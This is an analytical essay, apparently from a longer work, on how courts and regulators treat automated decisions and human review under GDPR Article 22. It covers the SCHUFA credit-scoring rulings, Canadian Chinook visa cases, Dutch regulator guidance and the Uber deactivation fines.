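Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, applied in October 2021 for a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators in British Columbia. An officer at the Canadian embassy in Ankara refused him in March 2022, saying that he might not leave Canada when his permit ended. The officer's notes criticised his business plan for forecasting first-year profits of more than $540,000 without evidence of any clients, and for budgeting for an office but not a warehouse.

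Haghshenas asked the courts to review the refusal, arguing that it relied on artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook and could not be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Canada's Federal Court (2023) dismissed his case. Justice Henry Brown accepted that AI had assembled input for the decision, although the department denies that Chinook uses AI in decision-making. But the evidence was that the decision had been made by a visa officer "and not by software". He therefore wrote that a court should examine the record and ask whether the decision was reasonable, whether or not anyone had used AI, because to do otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

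Even when an officer makes the decision, the officer may not have seen everything that mattered. The judge had little reason to pursue this point in Haghshenas's case, because Haghshenas objected to the software in general and the notes discussed his business plan in some detail. Karas and Asadi read the judgment as leaving room for a challenge by an applicant who can connect the tool to a specific error, such as a failure to consider important evidence.

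About ten weeks later, Justice Sébastien Grammond considered the case of Kimia Khosravi, also from Iran, who wanted to study hotel and tourism management in Canada. She had trained as an engineer and taken an MBA, then left engineering for tourism, and she planned to build a resort hotel on family land. The officer refused her in three stock sentences, which included a finding that the course seemed redundant given her earlier studies and work. The Federal Court (2023) quashed the refusal because the gist of her application had been lost, and sent the case to a different officer.

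Grammond did not know whether Chinook had caused the mistake, but he warned that if such a tool gives an officer a "truncated vision of the application", the decision may well be unreasonable. Brown had treated the use of the tool as irrelevant once an officer had decided. Grammond also looked to the officer's reasons, but recognised that the tool could be why they were inadequate.

Both judges compared the reasons with the file. That works when the reasons contradict the file, as they did in Khosravi's case. It works less well when an officer overlooks a helpful fact and gives a brief reason that is consistent with that fact. Visa officers do not have to give long reasons, and courts presume that they considered all the evidence unless an applicant shows otherwise. A judge can still object that the reasons are too thin, but the applicant may have trouble proving that the officer never saw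 a particular fact.

Evidence of what the officer saw on the screen would help, but courts have not insisted on it. In *Raja*, another 2023 case, the applicant lost partly because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss a key consideration. In *Mehrara* (2024), the applicants asked for the Chinook spreadsheet and the officer's working notes. The court held it did not need them, because the mismatch between the evidence and the reasons was enough to set the refusal aside. The judge cautioned, however, that routinely deleting material from Chinook may not be best practice.

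The applicants in *Mehrara* won without the spreadsheet. Other applicants may need such records more, because a court that corrects one refusal at a time cannot find out whether the tool leaves out the same kind of fact in thousands of files.

### Whether summaries leave more time for judgement

People miss things in long files even without a summary. An official reading page 43 of a transcript may have forgotten page 6, and a summary read first could show where to look. Summaries written by people also leave things out. If a colleague's note on Lena had omitted her father's illness, the recruiter still could not have distinguished her from Tomas.

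People vary in what they leave out of summaries. If 50 colleagues write the notes, one may habitually omit the reasons for career gaps while the others include them. If a single model writes them all, it may omit those reasons from every file. The employer can correct such a uniform fault everywhere by changing one set of instructions, but someone has to discover it first.

The 23 minutes saved can help the claimant only if the official spends them on the same case, for example by thinking about a difficult point of credibility. An official who starts the next case instead may decide more claims but gives each less attention. The Home Office's pilot did not establish how officials used the time. Since the tool's general release, monthly initial asylum decisions have been about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision has been 29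 per cent longer, according to an Open Rights Group analysis reported by EIN. Changes in staffing or in the mix of claims could explain these figures, so they do not show that the tool slows officials down, but they also do not support the claim that summaries have made the system faster.

In a fair test, researchers would randomly assign officials to work with the file alone, the file and a machine-written summary, or the file and a summary written by a colleague. All the officials would get the same files and the same total time. Before the test, a panel would read every file in full and agree on the right outcomes. The researchers would also record which pages each official opened.

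They would need to report the files with faulty summaries separately. Suppose one summary in ten is faulty, and machine summaries make officials 30 percentage points less accurate on files with faulty summaries but 4 points more accurate on the rest. Overall accuracy would rise by 0.6 points, so the summaries would look like a success on average even though people like Lena did much worse. The Home Office's pilot could not have detected this, because its specialists had already removed the summaries they knew to be faulty.

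## Scores passed from one organisation to another: the SCHUFA judgment and what followed

In the hypothetical employer's process, the software and the recruiter belong to the same organisation, but credit scores usually pass from one organisation to another. A credit agency calculates how likely someone is to pay their debts, and a bank uses the score when it answers a loan application. If the bank refuses, it can point to the score, and the agency can reply that banks choose their own customers.

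SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, says it holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), cites this figure. Opening a current account or taking out a mobile phone contract regularly leads to a credit check.

### Deciding and preparing to decide

Whether SCHUFA makes decisions under Article 22 depends partly on the meaning of "decision", which the GDPR does not define. A credit score looks like preparation under Bygrave's distinction between deciding and preparing to decide, since a bank can still lend to someone with a poor score. But Bygrave also said in 2001, about the GDPR's predecessor, that "decision" should be construed "broadly and somewhat loosely", as quoted by Davis and Schwemer.

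Davis and Schwemer's own reading of Article 22 includes recommendations. One objection is that this makes the word "solely" redundant. They reply that Article 22 still does not cover a decision with human input, but that an automated decision may have come before it. On this view, the hypothetical recruiter's choice among the 200 applicants is a human decision, and the score of 31 that the software gave Jonas may be a separate, automated one.

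The reply gives "solely" only a weak meaning, because almost every staged process contains some step that a computer takes alone. Whether Article 22 applies would then depend mostly on whether that step has a legal or similarly significant effect. Davis and Schwemer welcome this, because courts could ask what the automated step did to the applicant instead of whether a person's involvement was "meaningful", a word that Article 22 does not contain. But the new question is no easier to answer. To know how much the score affected Jonas, a court has to know what the recruiter would have done without it, and it would need much the same evidence to judge whether the recruiter's review was real.

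The drafting history gives them some support. When the European Commission explained its draft of the predecessor rule in 1992, it worried that a machine's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight. The drafters therefore had in mind people who defer to computers as well as fully automated processes.

### The refused loan

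The case that tested these arguments began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she considered wrong.

SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It groups people with comparable characteristics and assumes each will behave as others in the group have. A score of 90 per cent therefore means about 90 in 100 such people pay, and it can't show whether OQ is one of the other ten. SCHUFA would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions.

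OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether calculating a score can itself be a decision under Article 22. The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

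### How the CJEU applied the three conditions

The CJEU held that SCHUFA's scoring met all three of Article 22's conditions: a decision, solely automated processing and a serious enough effect.

The CJEU read "decision" broadly. Like Davis and Schwemer, it relied on recital 71, and it added that Article 22 refers to acts that significantly affect people as well as acts with legal effects. It concluded that a "decision" can include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. This reasoning is slightly circular, because the score counts as a decision partly due to the effects it can have, which are supposed to be a separate condition. The CJEU also gave no general test for telling a decision from a preparatory step.

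The CJEU dealt with "solely" in one paragraph and looked only at how SCHUFA produced the score. Everyone agreed that this scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question described it as automated. A loan officer at the bank could not make the score any less automated. Davis and Schwemer had answered the objection about "solely" in the same way six months earlier.

The third condition depends on how the loan officer uses the score. The Wiesbaden court found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU reasoned that if a bank "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score itself significantly affects the applicant.

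A bank's human review can therefore still take a score outside Article 22, by reducing the score's effect on the applicant. If loan officers examined every application and often lent to people with low scores, SCHUFA would still produce the scores by machine alone, but it would be hard to show that they affected applicants enough for Article 22 to apply. The objectors were right that "solely" would exclude fewer cases on a broad reading of "decision", but wrong if they thought human involvement would no longer matter.

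### A gap between two companies

The CJEU supported its reading with an argument from the rule's purpose. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. If only the bank's refusal could be a decision, OQ could not use this right to get an explanation from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, if its refusal was also automated, but a bank generally can't explain the score because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates it.

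The CJEU called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Davis and Schwemer had expected the court to take this view. They quoted an article co-written by the CJEU's president, according to which the court should interpret the law to fill gaps wherever possible.

This is a good argument for giving OQ a right to an explanation from someone, but a less direct one for calling the score a decision, which has much larger consequences. Legislators could have filled the gap by requiring banks to obtain the explanation from the agency and pass it on, and scoring would then have remained lawful under the ordinary rules. The CJEU had to apply the existing articles, which tie the right to an explanation to the prohibition.

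As a result, SCHUFA may not produce such scores unless an exception in Article 22 applies. One exception requires a contract with "a data controller", meaning an organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. SCHUFA has no contract with most of the people it scores. The term could be read to include the bank, but the score would also have to be necessary for the loan. Explicit consent, another exception, is as doubtful for people who need a loan or a phone as it is for job applicants.

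That leaves authorisation by national law. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allowed companies to use scores only if, for example, the method was scientifically recognised and did not rely on addresses alone. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the section covered the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide the point, but added that if section 31 proved incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be acting without a legal basis and automatically breaching the prohibition.

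### How strong is "strongly"?

The CJEU did not define "draws strongly", and other wordings in the case suggest different thresholds. Elsewhere in the judgment, the court describes the score as playing a "determining role". The Advocate General, who advises the court before it rules, had written of a bank that gives the score "paramount importance". In German, the language of the case, the judgment has *maßgeblich abhängt* (closer to "decisively depends") where the English has "draws strongly". A bank that gives a score 40 per cent of the weight in its decision draws on it strongly in the everyday sense, but hardly gives it paramount importance.

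The weight a person gives a score can also differ from the score's effect on the outcome. In the earlier calculation about Jonas, the recruiter relied mainly on their own judgement, but the machine score still more than halved his chance of going forward.

The Wiesbaden court's measure, how often refusal follows a low score, also doesn't show whether a bank relies on the score. Suppose one bank's computer uses the score to refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with low scores. At a second bank, officers study each applicant's accounts without seeing the score and also refuse 95, because most people with low scores have unpaid debts that show up in the accounts. The refusal rates are the same, but only the first bank relies on the score. The CJEU did not have to distinguish these situations because it took the facts as the Wiesbaden court had found them.

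The same agency could make Article 22 decisions about some people and not others. A bank may refuse everyone below a certain score, accept everyone above a higher one, and have an officer examine those in between. For people in the middle, the score does little more than trigger that examination. SCHUFA would then have decided about the people at the bottom, and arguably those at the top, and the bank's choice of thresholds would determine who falls into each group.

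It is also unclear whether the judgment covers a score that determines the price of a contract but not whether the contract is made. The Wiesbaden court observed that scores normally determine "whether and how" a company contracts with someone, but the CJEU's answer refers to establishing, implementing or ending a contract. If a bank charges someone 9 per cent interest instead of 5 because of their score, they still get the loan, but borrowing €10,000 for a year costs them roughly €400 more.

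### Scores that stay within one organisation

The CJEU's answer concerns a credit agency that sends its score to a third party. An assessment company that rated job applicants and sold the results to many employers would be in a very similar position. Jonas could argue that the company had made a decision about him when it scored him 31, provided the employer drew strongly on the score.

The argument from a gap in protection is weaker here because the hypothetical employer runs the software itself. It cannot shift responsibility to a second company, and it can find out how its own software works. But if the recruiter's choice is the only decision and counts as human, Jonas still has no right to an Article 15 explanation of the score from anybody, even though the score did him the same harm. The CJEU also based its reading of "decision" on the wording of Article 22 and on recital 71, neither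 of which mentions third parties.

The best reason not to extend the judgment to scores used within one organisation is again the word "solely". When an organisation's own employee reviews its score, a court can naturally treat the scoring and the review as one process and ask whether the employee's part was real. If every internal score were a separate decision, courts would rarely need to ask that question.

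Software suppliers fall between the two situations. The Wiesbaden court asked about a score that one controller sends to another. A supplier that runs the scoring purely on the employer's instructions is normally a *processor*, which handles data on a controller's behalf, so the employer would be the only controller. Recruiters at two employers could follow the same program equally closely, yet the SCHUFA judgment might apply directly to only one of the employers because their contracts with the supplier differed. That would be strange, because the rule is concerned with effects on applicants.

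### Who has to prove what the bank did

The CJEU did not settle who must prove that a bank drew strongly on a score. Applicants know that the bank refused them but usually not why, and in the following years German courts disagreed about how much an applicant has to show.

The regional court in Bayreuth took a lenient view on 29 April 2025, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025). The claimant had repeatedly applied to different lenders for consumer loans of about €2,500 or €3,000 and been turned down. She told the court that she felt like an outcast. SCHUFA replied that she had to prove, for each refusal, that a particular company had relied decisively on its score. It added that its contracts forbade customers to process the scores further by automated means.

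Since companies pay for scores, the court presumed that they rely on them. It added that lenders in mass business would only very unusually check an application individually after receiving a bad score, though they might treat the score as one of several factors for much larger loans. SCHUFA could rebut the presumption but offered no evidence of how its customers decided. The clause in its contracts banning automated processing was not enough, because it does not show what a bank's staff do when they see a bad score.

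The claimant still had to show that a company had refused her a specific transaction. The judge went through the list of SCHUFA's enquiries with her, and she ruled some of them out. SCHUFA answered only that it did not know about the refusals. The court noted that SCHUFA could have asked its customers.

LG Bayreuth found that no exception applied, holding that section 31 did not authorise the scoring. It awarded the claimant €3,000 in damages and ordered SCHUFA to explain the scores. But it rejected her broader demands, including a declaration that SCHUFA's automated scoring of her was unlawful in general. The court remarked that SCHUFA could calculate whatever it liked as long as no score had a significant effect on a customer's decision. The claimant had to pay three-quarters of the costs.

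The regional court in Bamberg also ruled against SCHUFA in 2025, but higher courts were less receptive to such claims. In June, OLG Nürnberg (2025), Nuremberg's higher regional court, gave notice that it intended to dismiss a similar appeal because its judges unanimously agreed that the appeal obviously had no prospect of success and raised no question of fundamental importance. In July, OLG München (2025) announced the same intention in a Munich case. In its view, the legitimate interests of the agency, its customers and the credit sector regularly justify this kind of data processing, and the GDPR requires courts to weigh the interests in each case rather than ban scoring altogether.

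The courts' positions overlap more than their results suggest. The Bayreuth court also refused to condemn scoring in the abstract. A legitimate interest makes processing lawful under Article 6 of the GDPR, but it is not among the exceptions in Article 22. The CJEU requires a score that counts as an automated decision to satisfy both articles, so the legitimate interests raised by the Munich court cannot by themselves justify such a score. In practice, the courts disagreed about proof, and Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), took up that disagreement in October 2026.

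### The October 2026 judgments

The BGH ruled on four parallel cases on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the main one. In October 2023 a man received a letter from SCHUFA with a table of every score it had sent to its customers in the past year. For each score, the table gave a probability that he would pay and a risk rating for various types of data, such as past payment problems and the length of his credit history. The probabilities for enquiries from the same bank ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter contained no explanation for the differences. The letter also included a "base score" of 20.22 per cent.

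He sued for an explanation. The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed this part of his claim, but the higher regional court in Dresden partly allowed it. The Dresden court ordered SCHUFA to tell him the weights of the criteria that most strongly influenced his score and to explain how informative the score was, but did not require it to disclose the algorithm. SCHUFA appealed.

The BGH agreed with Dresden that there was a decision and that it was solely automated. It held that SCHUFA makes the decision when it calculates the score, even before sending it to a bank. Dresden had considered it irrelevant whether the score had harmed the man, but the BGH disagreed. A score significantly affects someone only if a third party relies on it decisively when choosing whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

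This partly answers Binns and Veale's question about possible and realised effects, since the BGH requires a realised effect for the right to an explanation. The distinction matters for the base score, which SCHUFA says it calculates only to inform the person concerned and never sends to anyone else. The Dresden court now has to establish whether that is true. If it is, the base score falls outside Article 22, however low it is.

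SCHUFA therefore has the same difficulty as the employer with its filter. It needs an exception under Article 22 before it calculates a score, but whether the article covers that score depends on what a bank does afterwards.

On proof, the BGH was much closer to the Bayreuth court than to the courts in Munich or Nuremberg. The claimant has the burden of proof in principle. But rights under EU law must be enforceable in practice, and none of the three parties involved here has all the information. So the claimant needs to show only that the agency sent a score to a company, and that the company or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around the same time. A court will then presume that the company relied decisively on the score, and the agency has to cast doubt on that.

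According to Pfitzer, the BGH expressly departed from the stricter standards of several higher regional courts, including those in Berlin, Brandenburg, Hamm, Munich, Nuremberg and Stuttgart. It was also not persuaded by the argument that German banking law obliges banks to assess creditworthiness themselves. Such a duty doesn't establish how much weight the score has in practice.

Timing is imperfect evidence, since a bank may check someone's score and refuse them the same day because they have just lost their job. Suppose 100 people are refused soon after a bank receives their scores, and the score was decisive for 70 of them. If applicants had to prove what happened inside the bank, most of the 70 would probably fail. With the presumption, all 100 can get an explanation unless SCHUFA finds out what happened in the other 30 cases. An unnecessary explanation makes some work for SCHUFA, but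 wrongly refusing one can leave a person unable to correct a mistake that will also affect their application to the next bank. It is therefore reasonable to accept some errors in the applicants' favour.

The Bayreuth court had based part of its reasoning on bad scores. The BGH's two requirements apply whether the score was good or bad, but SCHUFA could easily cast doubt on the presumption if the score was good. Delay could cause more difficulty, because if the bank asks for payslips after seeing the score and refuses three months later, the applicant will find it harder to argue that the score and the refusal are connected.

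The BGH set aside the Dresden rulings to the extent that SCHUFA had lost, and sent all four cases back. In the main case, the Dresden court must now examine whether a company relied on any of the man's scores. He can also reword his demands, because the BGH found two phrases in the Dresden court's order too vague: the criteria that influence the score "most strongly", and the score's "informative value".

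Commentators differ on who won. Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, sees more clarity for consumers but also higher hurdles, while Pfitzer thinks the BGH made proof considerably easier. Both are right, because the man in the main case needs to show more than the court in Dresden had required of him, but less than the courts in Munich or Nuremberg would have required.

### What an explanation has to contain

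To decide what the explanation must contain, the BGH relied on a second CJEU judgment on credit scoring, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of 27 February 2025. Under that judgment, a person subject to an automated decision is entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be precise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. The agency need not hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, but the person must be able to understand which of their data it used and how.

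The 2023 letter fell short of this. It listed types of data with ratings from "++" down to a minus sign. According to Pfitzer, the BGH requires SCHUFA to explain the criteria behind such ratings and how it weights the types of data against each other. SCHUFA must also address obvious questions, such as why the same person has widely different scores. It could not refuse simply by invoking trade secrets, because a court or data protection authority has to weigh its interest in secrecy against the person's interests.

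LG Bayreuth had gone further and prescribed a method. For each piece of data, SCHUFA had to state what the score would have been without it. If *f* is the scoring formula and *D* the person's data, the influence of item *i* is:

*f*(*D*) − *f*(*D* without *i*)

This shows the claimant how much each item lowered her score without revealing *f*. It can fail when several items affect the score in the same way. Suppose her score is 70 per cent and she has two unpaid bills, either of which is enough to put her in a high-risk group. Removing either bill alone leaves the score at 70, so neither seems to matter, but removing both would raise it to 90. The court foresaw this problem and ordered SCHUFA to group similar items that made no difference on their own.

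Such answers reveal something about the formula, and a competitor could begin to reconstruct it if thousands of people pooled theirs. This gives SCHUFA a more specific trade-secret argument than a general refusal would.

The BGH also held that the GDPR does not entitle people to an account of a score's informative value, because the scientific soundness of a scoring model goes beyond the right of access. Someone can therefore learn that frequent credit applications lowered their score, but not whether SCHUFA has good evidence that frequent applicants are less likely to pay. They can use the explanation to correct their data but will find it harder to challenge the pattern that SCHUFA applied to them.

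### An explanation only after the harm

The lawsuits concerned letters from 2023 and a scoring model that SCHUFA began to replace in spring 2026. Hubrig (2026) writes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, a commentary for the digital rights site netzpolitik.org, that many people therefore regarded the judgments as unimportant. Hubrig disagrees, because the BGH was interpreting the GDPR and its interpretation will apply to later models too.

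Hubrig welcomes the presumption that SCHUFA's score caused a refusal if the refusal came immediately after SCHUFA sent the score, and calls it the "lightning and thunder rule". The commentary goes a little too far in describing this as a reversal of the burden of proof. According to Pfitzer, the burden stays with the claimant, and SCHUFA only has to cast doubt on the presumption, which is easier than proving that the bank decided on other grounds.

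Hubrig's main criticism is that people get a full explanation only after they have suffered a disadvantage. Someone who plans to apply for a mortgage next year and wants to know what is lowering their score has to wait until a bank turns them down. In Hubrig's view, this reduces the right of access from a means of self-determination to a way of limiting damage.

SCHUFA must still tell people what data it holds about them, and they can have errors corrected before they apply. But they may need the weights to know which error is worth pursuing. The GDPR's structure also supports the criticism. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to inform people early, in some cases when they collect the data, about automated decisions and the logic involved, and the CJEU listed these duties among the consequences of its ruling. A test that depends on an actual refusal works for a request made afterwards,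 but it is hard to apply to a duty that arises before there is a score or a refusal.

The BGH could answer that Article 22 requires a significant effect, and that a score nobody has used doesn't have one. That is a fair reading of "significantly affects", but it gives people who could still avoid a refusal a weaker right to an explanation than people who have already been refused.

### The new scoring rule in German law

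After the SCHUFA judgment, the German government proposed a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act to give scoring a firmer legal basis. The governing coalition collapsed before parliament voted on the bill, and the Bayreuth court noted in its April 2025 ruling that the bill had lapsed with the old parliament. A new provision has since become law and, according to Hubrig, took effect on 20 November 2026, a month after the BGH's judgments.

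The CJEU has set conditions for a national law that authorises automated decisions. The law must oblige agencies to use appropriate statistical methods, keep the risk of errors low and prevent discrimination. It must also provide the same safeguards as the contract and consent exceptions, including human intervention. It cannot fix in advance, for every case, the result of weighing agencies' interests against those of individuals. Courts can therefore still examine whether section 37a meets the GDPR's requirements.

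Even if scores on which banks rely decisively are authorised, and therefore lawful, they remain automated decisions under Article 22, so the right to an explanation still applies. In any case, the BGH held that this right does not depend on whether the automated decision was permissible.

The right to human intervention is harder to make useful when two organisations share a decision. If the score counts as the decision, the person who must intervene works at SCHUFA. The Bayreuth court found in 2025 that SCHUFA's process for calculating scores did not provide for such intervention, although people could dispute individual pieces of data. The applicant may need help from both organisations, because only SCHUFA can change the score and only the bank can grant the loan. By the time a SCHUFA employee discovers that a missed payment was the bank's own mistake and raises the score, the bank may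 have closed the application.

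## When a human step counts as real involvement under Article 22

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU looked only at how a machine had produced the score, so it did not have to judge a reviewer's work. When an employer scores its own applicants and has its own recruiter review them, the question is instead how much the recruiter has to do before the decision stops being "solely" automated.

A group of national data protection authorities adopted the main European guidelines on this question, WP251, in 2017, and its successor, the EDPB, later endorsed them. To prevent rubber-stamping, WP251 requires human oversight to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record how far people are involved, and at which stage, in its data protection impact assessment, the written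 risk analysis that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing.

The hypothetical recruiter has authority and competence, because she can hire any of the 200 applicants who reach her and knows how to judge them. But she may not consider all the relevant data. If she reads only the summary of Lena's application, she doesn't know that Lena stopped working to nurse her father. The guidelines state only that a reviewer "should" consider all the relevant data, which leaves it unclear whether an incomplete review makes the decision an automated one or just a poor human one.

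The guidelines also mix what a reviewer has the power to do with what she actually does. Suppose one recruiter reads every file closely and agrees with the software about all 200 applicants, while another accepts all 200 results unread. Both have the same powers and produce the same results. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish regulator AEPD, requires a person's participation to be active and not just symbolic. That excludes the second recruiter, but to tell the two apart, an inspector needs evidence of how each worked. Courts and regulators have therefore started to look beyond individual files. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna found them examining how an organisation is structured, who reports to whom and how well it trains its staff.

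### What the Dutch regulator asks about reviewers

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, AP) gives the most detailed official account of what makes a review real. It published a consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, in March 2025 and a final version in July. The draft is written for the people who design a review process and those who carry it out.

In the draft, the AP expects reviewers to be able to bring in facts that the software lacks. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer could quickly see that the worker had been at the dentist. If reviewers cannot decide for themselves which facts matter, the decision may still count as solely automated in the AP's view. Reviewers also need to understand in general how the algorithm reaches its results. If no one person can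 master both the subject and the software, the AP suggests using a team.

Formal authority isn't enough for the AP. In another example, a manager gets an automated email about an underperforming employee and sees that it concerns the wrong person, but nobody has told the manager how to change anything in the system. Reviewers may also hesitate to intervene if their employer punishes mistakes harshly.

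The AP sets no minimum time for a review, because the right amount depends on the decision, but it treats daily targets as a warning sign. It also considers when the person comes in. If a reviewer only checks a finished output, the decision has "essentially already been made", so the reviewer has less influence than one who draws a conclusion from several pieces of information. The AP contrasts software that labels a pupil a "slacker" with software that gives a teacher various data about the pupil. But it accepts that analysing a finished output thoroughly can still be meaningful if this happens before the final decision.

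Some of the draft's suggestions are meant to keep reviewers from simply following the output. An organisation can ask reviewers to decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result, or add randomly chosen people to the group that the algorithm selected. The employer could add 20 rejected applications to the recruiter's pile without telling her which they are, so she could no longer assume that everyone in the pile had passed the filter.

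One of the AP's hiring examples shows why a capable reviewer may still defer to a software score. After an interview, an assessor believes that a candidate lacks leadership qualities, but software has given the candidate a 9 based on a cover letter. The assessor's view rests on experience and is hard to put into words, whereas the 9 looks precise. An employer makes this imbalance worse if it asks for written reasons only when staff depart from the score.

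The AP did not intend the draft as a checklist, so the employer can't learn from it whether ten minutes per file is enough. The final version also doesn't address when an outcome is a "decision" or when it affects someone substantially, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The guidance can therefore help the employer improve its treatment of the 200 applicants whom the recruiter reviews. It offers much less help with the other 800, because the employer argues that the filter's output isn't the decision.

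### Four rulings compared

Mike describes four rulings on organisations that defended an automated process by pointing to the people involved in it.

| Case | What people did | Ruling on human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Exam proctoring, Portuguese regulator, 2021 | Professors would decide whether to investigate students, using a score for likely cheating | Not enough |
| Uber dismissals, Amsterdam Court of Appeal, 2023 | Staff in Kraków reviewed fraud findings, according to Uber | Not enough |
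| Caixabank, Spanish regulator, 2021 | Bank employees set credit and prices for customers whom the bank had profiled | Enough |
| Grindr, Spanish regulator, 2022 | Employees analysed automated signals before removing content or blocking accounts | Enough |

The Portuguese case concerned software that a university was proposing to use. It would analyse students' biometric patterns through their webcams and calculate how likely each was to be cheating. The university argued that its professors would have the final say. The regulator answered that the professors would have no guidance on how to interpret the scores and no criteria for departing from them, so they might come to confirm the system's results routinely. Because the professors had not used the software yet, the regulator judged their likely behaviour from the way the university had set up the process.

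A professor with no guidance can easily misread such a score. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students cheat, and the software flags 16 of them along with 5 per cent of the honest students, which is 49 people. Only 16 of the 65 flagged students have cheated, about one in four. A professor who sees "high likelihood of fraud" and doesn't know this will probably assume that most flagged students cheated. But a professor who knows the student and watches the recording has independent evidence, so written criteria may not always be necessary. The Portuguese reasoning is strongest where the reviewer has little evidence besides the score.

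The Uber case depended more on what the company could prove. Uber had ended four drivers' access to its platform after its software detected fraud, and told the court that staff in Kraków had reviewed the findings. It could not prove what those staff had done, and the drivers had no real chance to give their side. The court applied Article 22 and ordered Uber to disclose how it had reached the decisions. An Amsterdam court later ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*, 2023).

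If the hypothetical employer faced the same question, a signature next to each name would be weak evidence. The employer would need to show who reviewed an application, what that person looked at and what she could have changed. Mike cites a stricter formulation by the legal scholar Claudio Sarra, under which the organisation must prove that a person intervened in the individual case in a way that would have altered the outcome. Taken literally, this is too strict, because it would exclude a recruiter who reads an application for an hour and then agrees with the software. A better test is whether she would have reached a different result if the evidence had called for one.

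In the two Spanish decisions, by contrast, the human step counted as real involvement because employees weighed the automated output as one part of their own judgement. Caixabank still had to pay €6 million because it had not properly told customers about the profiles and had relied on invalid consent. Mike doubts whether a decision like the one on Grindr can rest merely on employees having looked at the signals, especially on platforms that moderate millions of items a day. In its draft, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens quotes research on a large social network whose moderators typically had only a few seconds for each piece of content.

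Staffing figures would help a regulator check such a claim. A platform that flags 100,000 items a day and gives each one five seconds of human review needs about 17 people working eight-hour shifts. At two minutes per item, it needs more than 400. If the platform employs 20 moderators, its claim to review each item carefully can't be accurate.

Mike's reading of SCHUFA as confirming the Portuguese approach to rubber-stamping is generous, since the CJEU did not examine how any reviewer worked. The national rulings are better evidence of what authorities count as real involvement, but they are few, and the two Spanish decisions predate SCHUFA. After SCHUFA, a profile like Caixabank's could count as a decision in itself if employees drew strongly on it.

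People who only design or configure a system do not count as reviewers of individual cases. Foodinho, an Italian food delivery company, argued that its system fell outside Article 22 because employees had set the parameters by hand. Italy's regulator rejected this argument in June 2021 because the algorithm then ran without human input on any particular rider. Finland's regulator had taken a similar view in 2019 of the lender Svea Ekonomi, which automatically excluded credit applicants by age. Both decisions count against the argument that a manager who sets simple hiring criteria makes the decision and the filter only carries it out. On this approach, no human was involved in rejecting the 800, even if the recruiter chose the filter's threshold herself.

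### Sorting jobseekers in Austria

Austria's public employment service developed a system called AMAS that predicted each jobseeker's chance of finding work from characteristics such as age, gender, education, caring duties and health, and placed jobseekers in three groups. Counsellors used these groups to decide how much help people would get, directing intensive support to the middle group and less to the group with the lowest predicted chances.

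Austria's data protection authority found the processing unlawful. The Federal Administrative Court, which is not the country's highest administrative court, overturned that finding. According to Mike, the court relied on a public interest laid down in statute.

A statutory public interest may make it lawful to process jobseekers' data, but it does not show that a counsellor's involvement is real. The ruling also predates SCHUFA. A court applying SCHUFA would have to ask how strongly counsellors draw on the classification when assigning support. If, after meeting a 55-year-old carer, counsellors can easily move her from the lowest group to the middle one, and sometimes do, her placement is only a starting point, but if she stays in the lowest group whatever they learn about her, the software has in effect decided what help she gets.

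### The €825 million fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000 for deactivating drivers' accounts automatically. The case began in France, where the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed a collective complaint in 2020 and extended it in 2021, according to the French regulator CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026). The organisation represented 171 drivers. The AP took over the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

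The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the findings on events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily deactivated a driver's account if it flagged the driver for suspected fraud or if customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, it deactivated the account permanently. Drivers had no income from Uber while their accounts were deactivated. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) concluded that Uber had breached the prohibition on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the practices.

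CNIL reports that the AP found a "complete absence of human intervention" in both the temporary and the permanent deactivations. The AP therefore did not have to decide whether limited human review was enough, which made its finding simpler than the one about the reviewers in Kraków.

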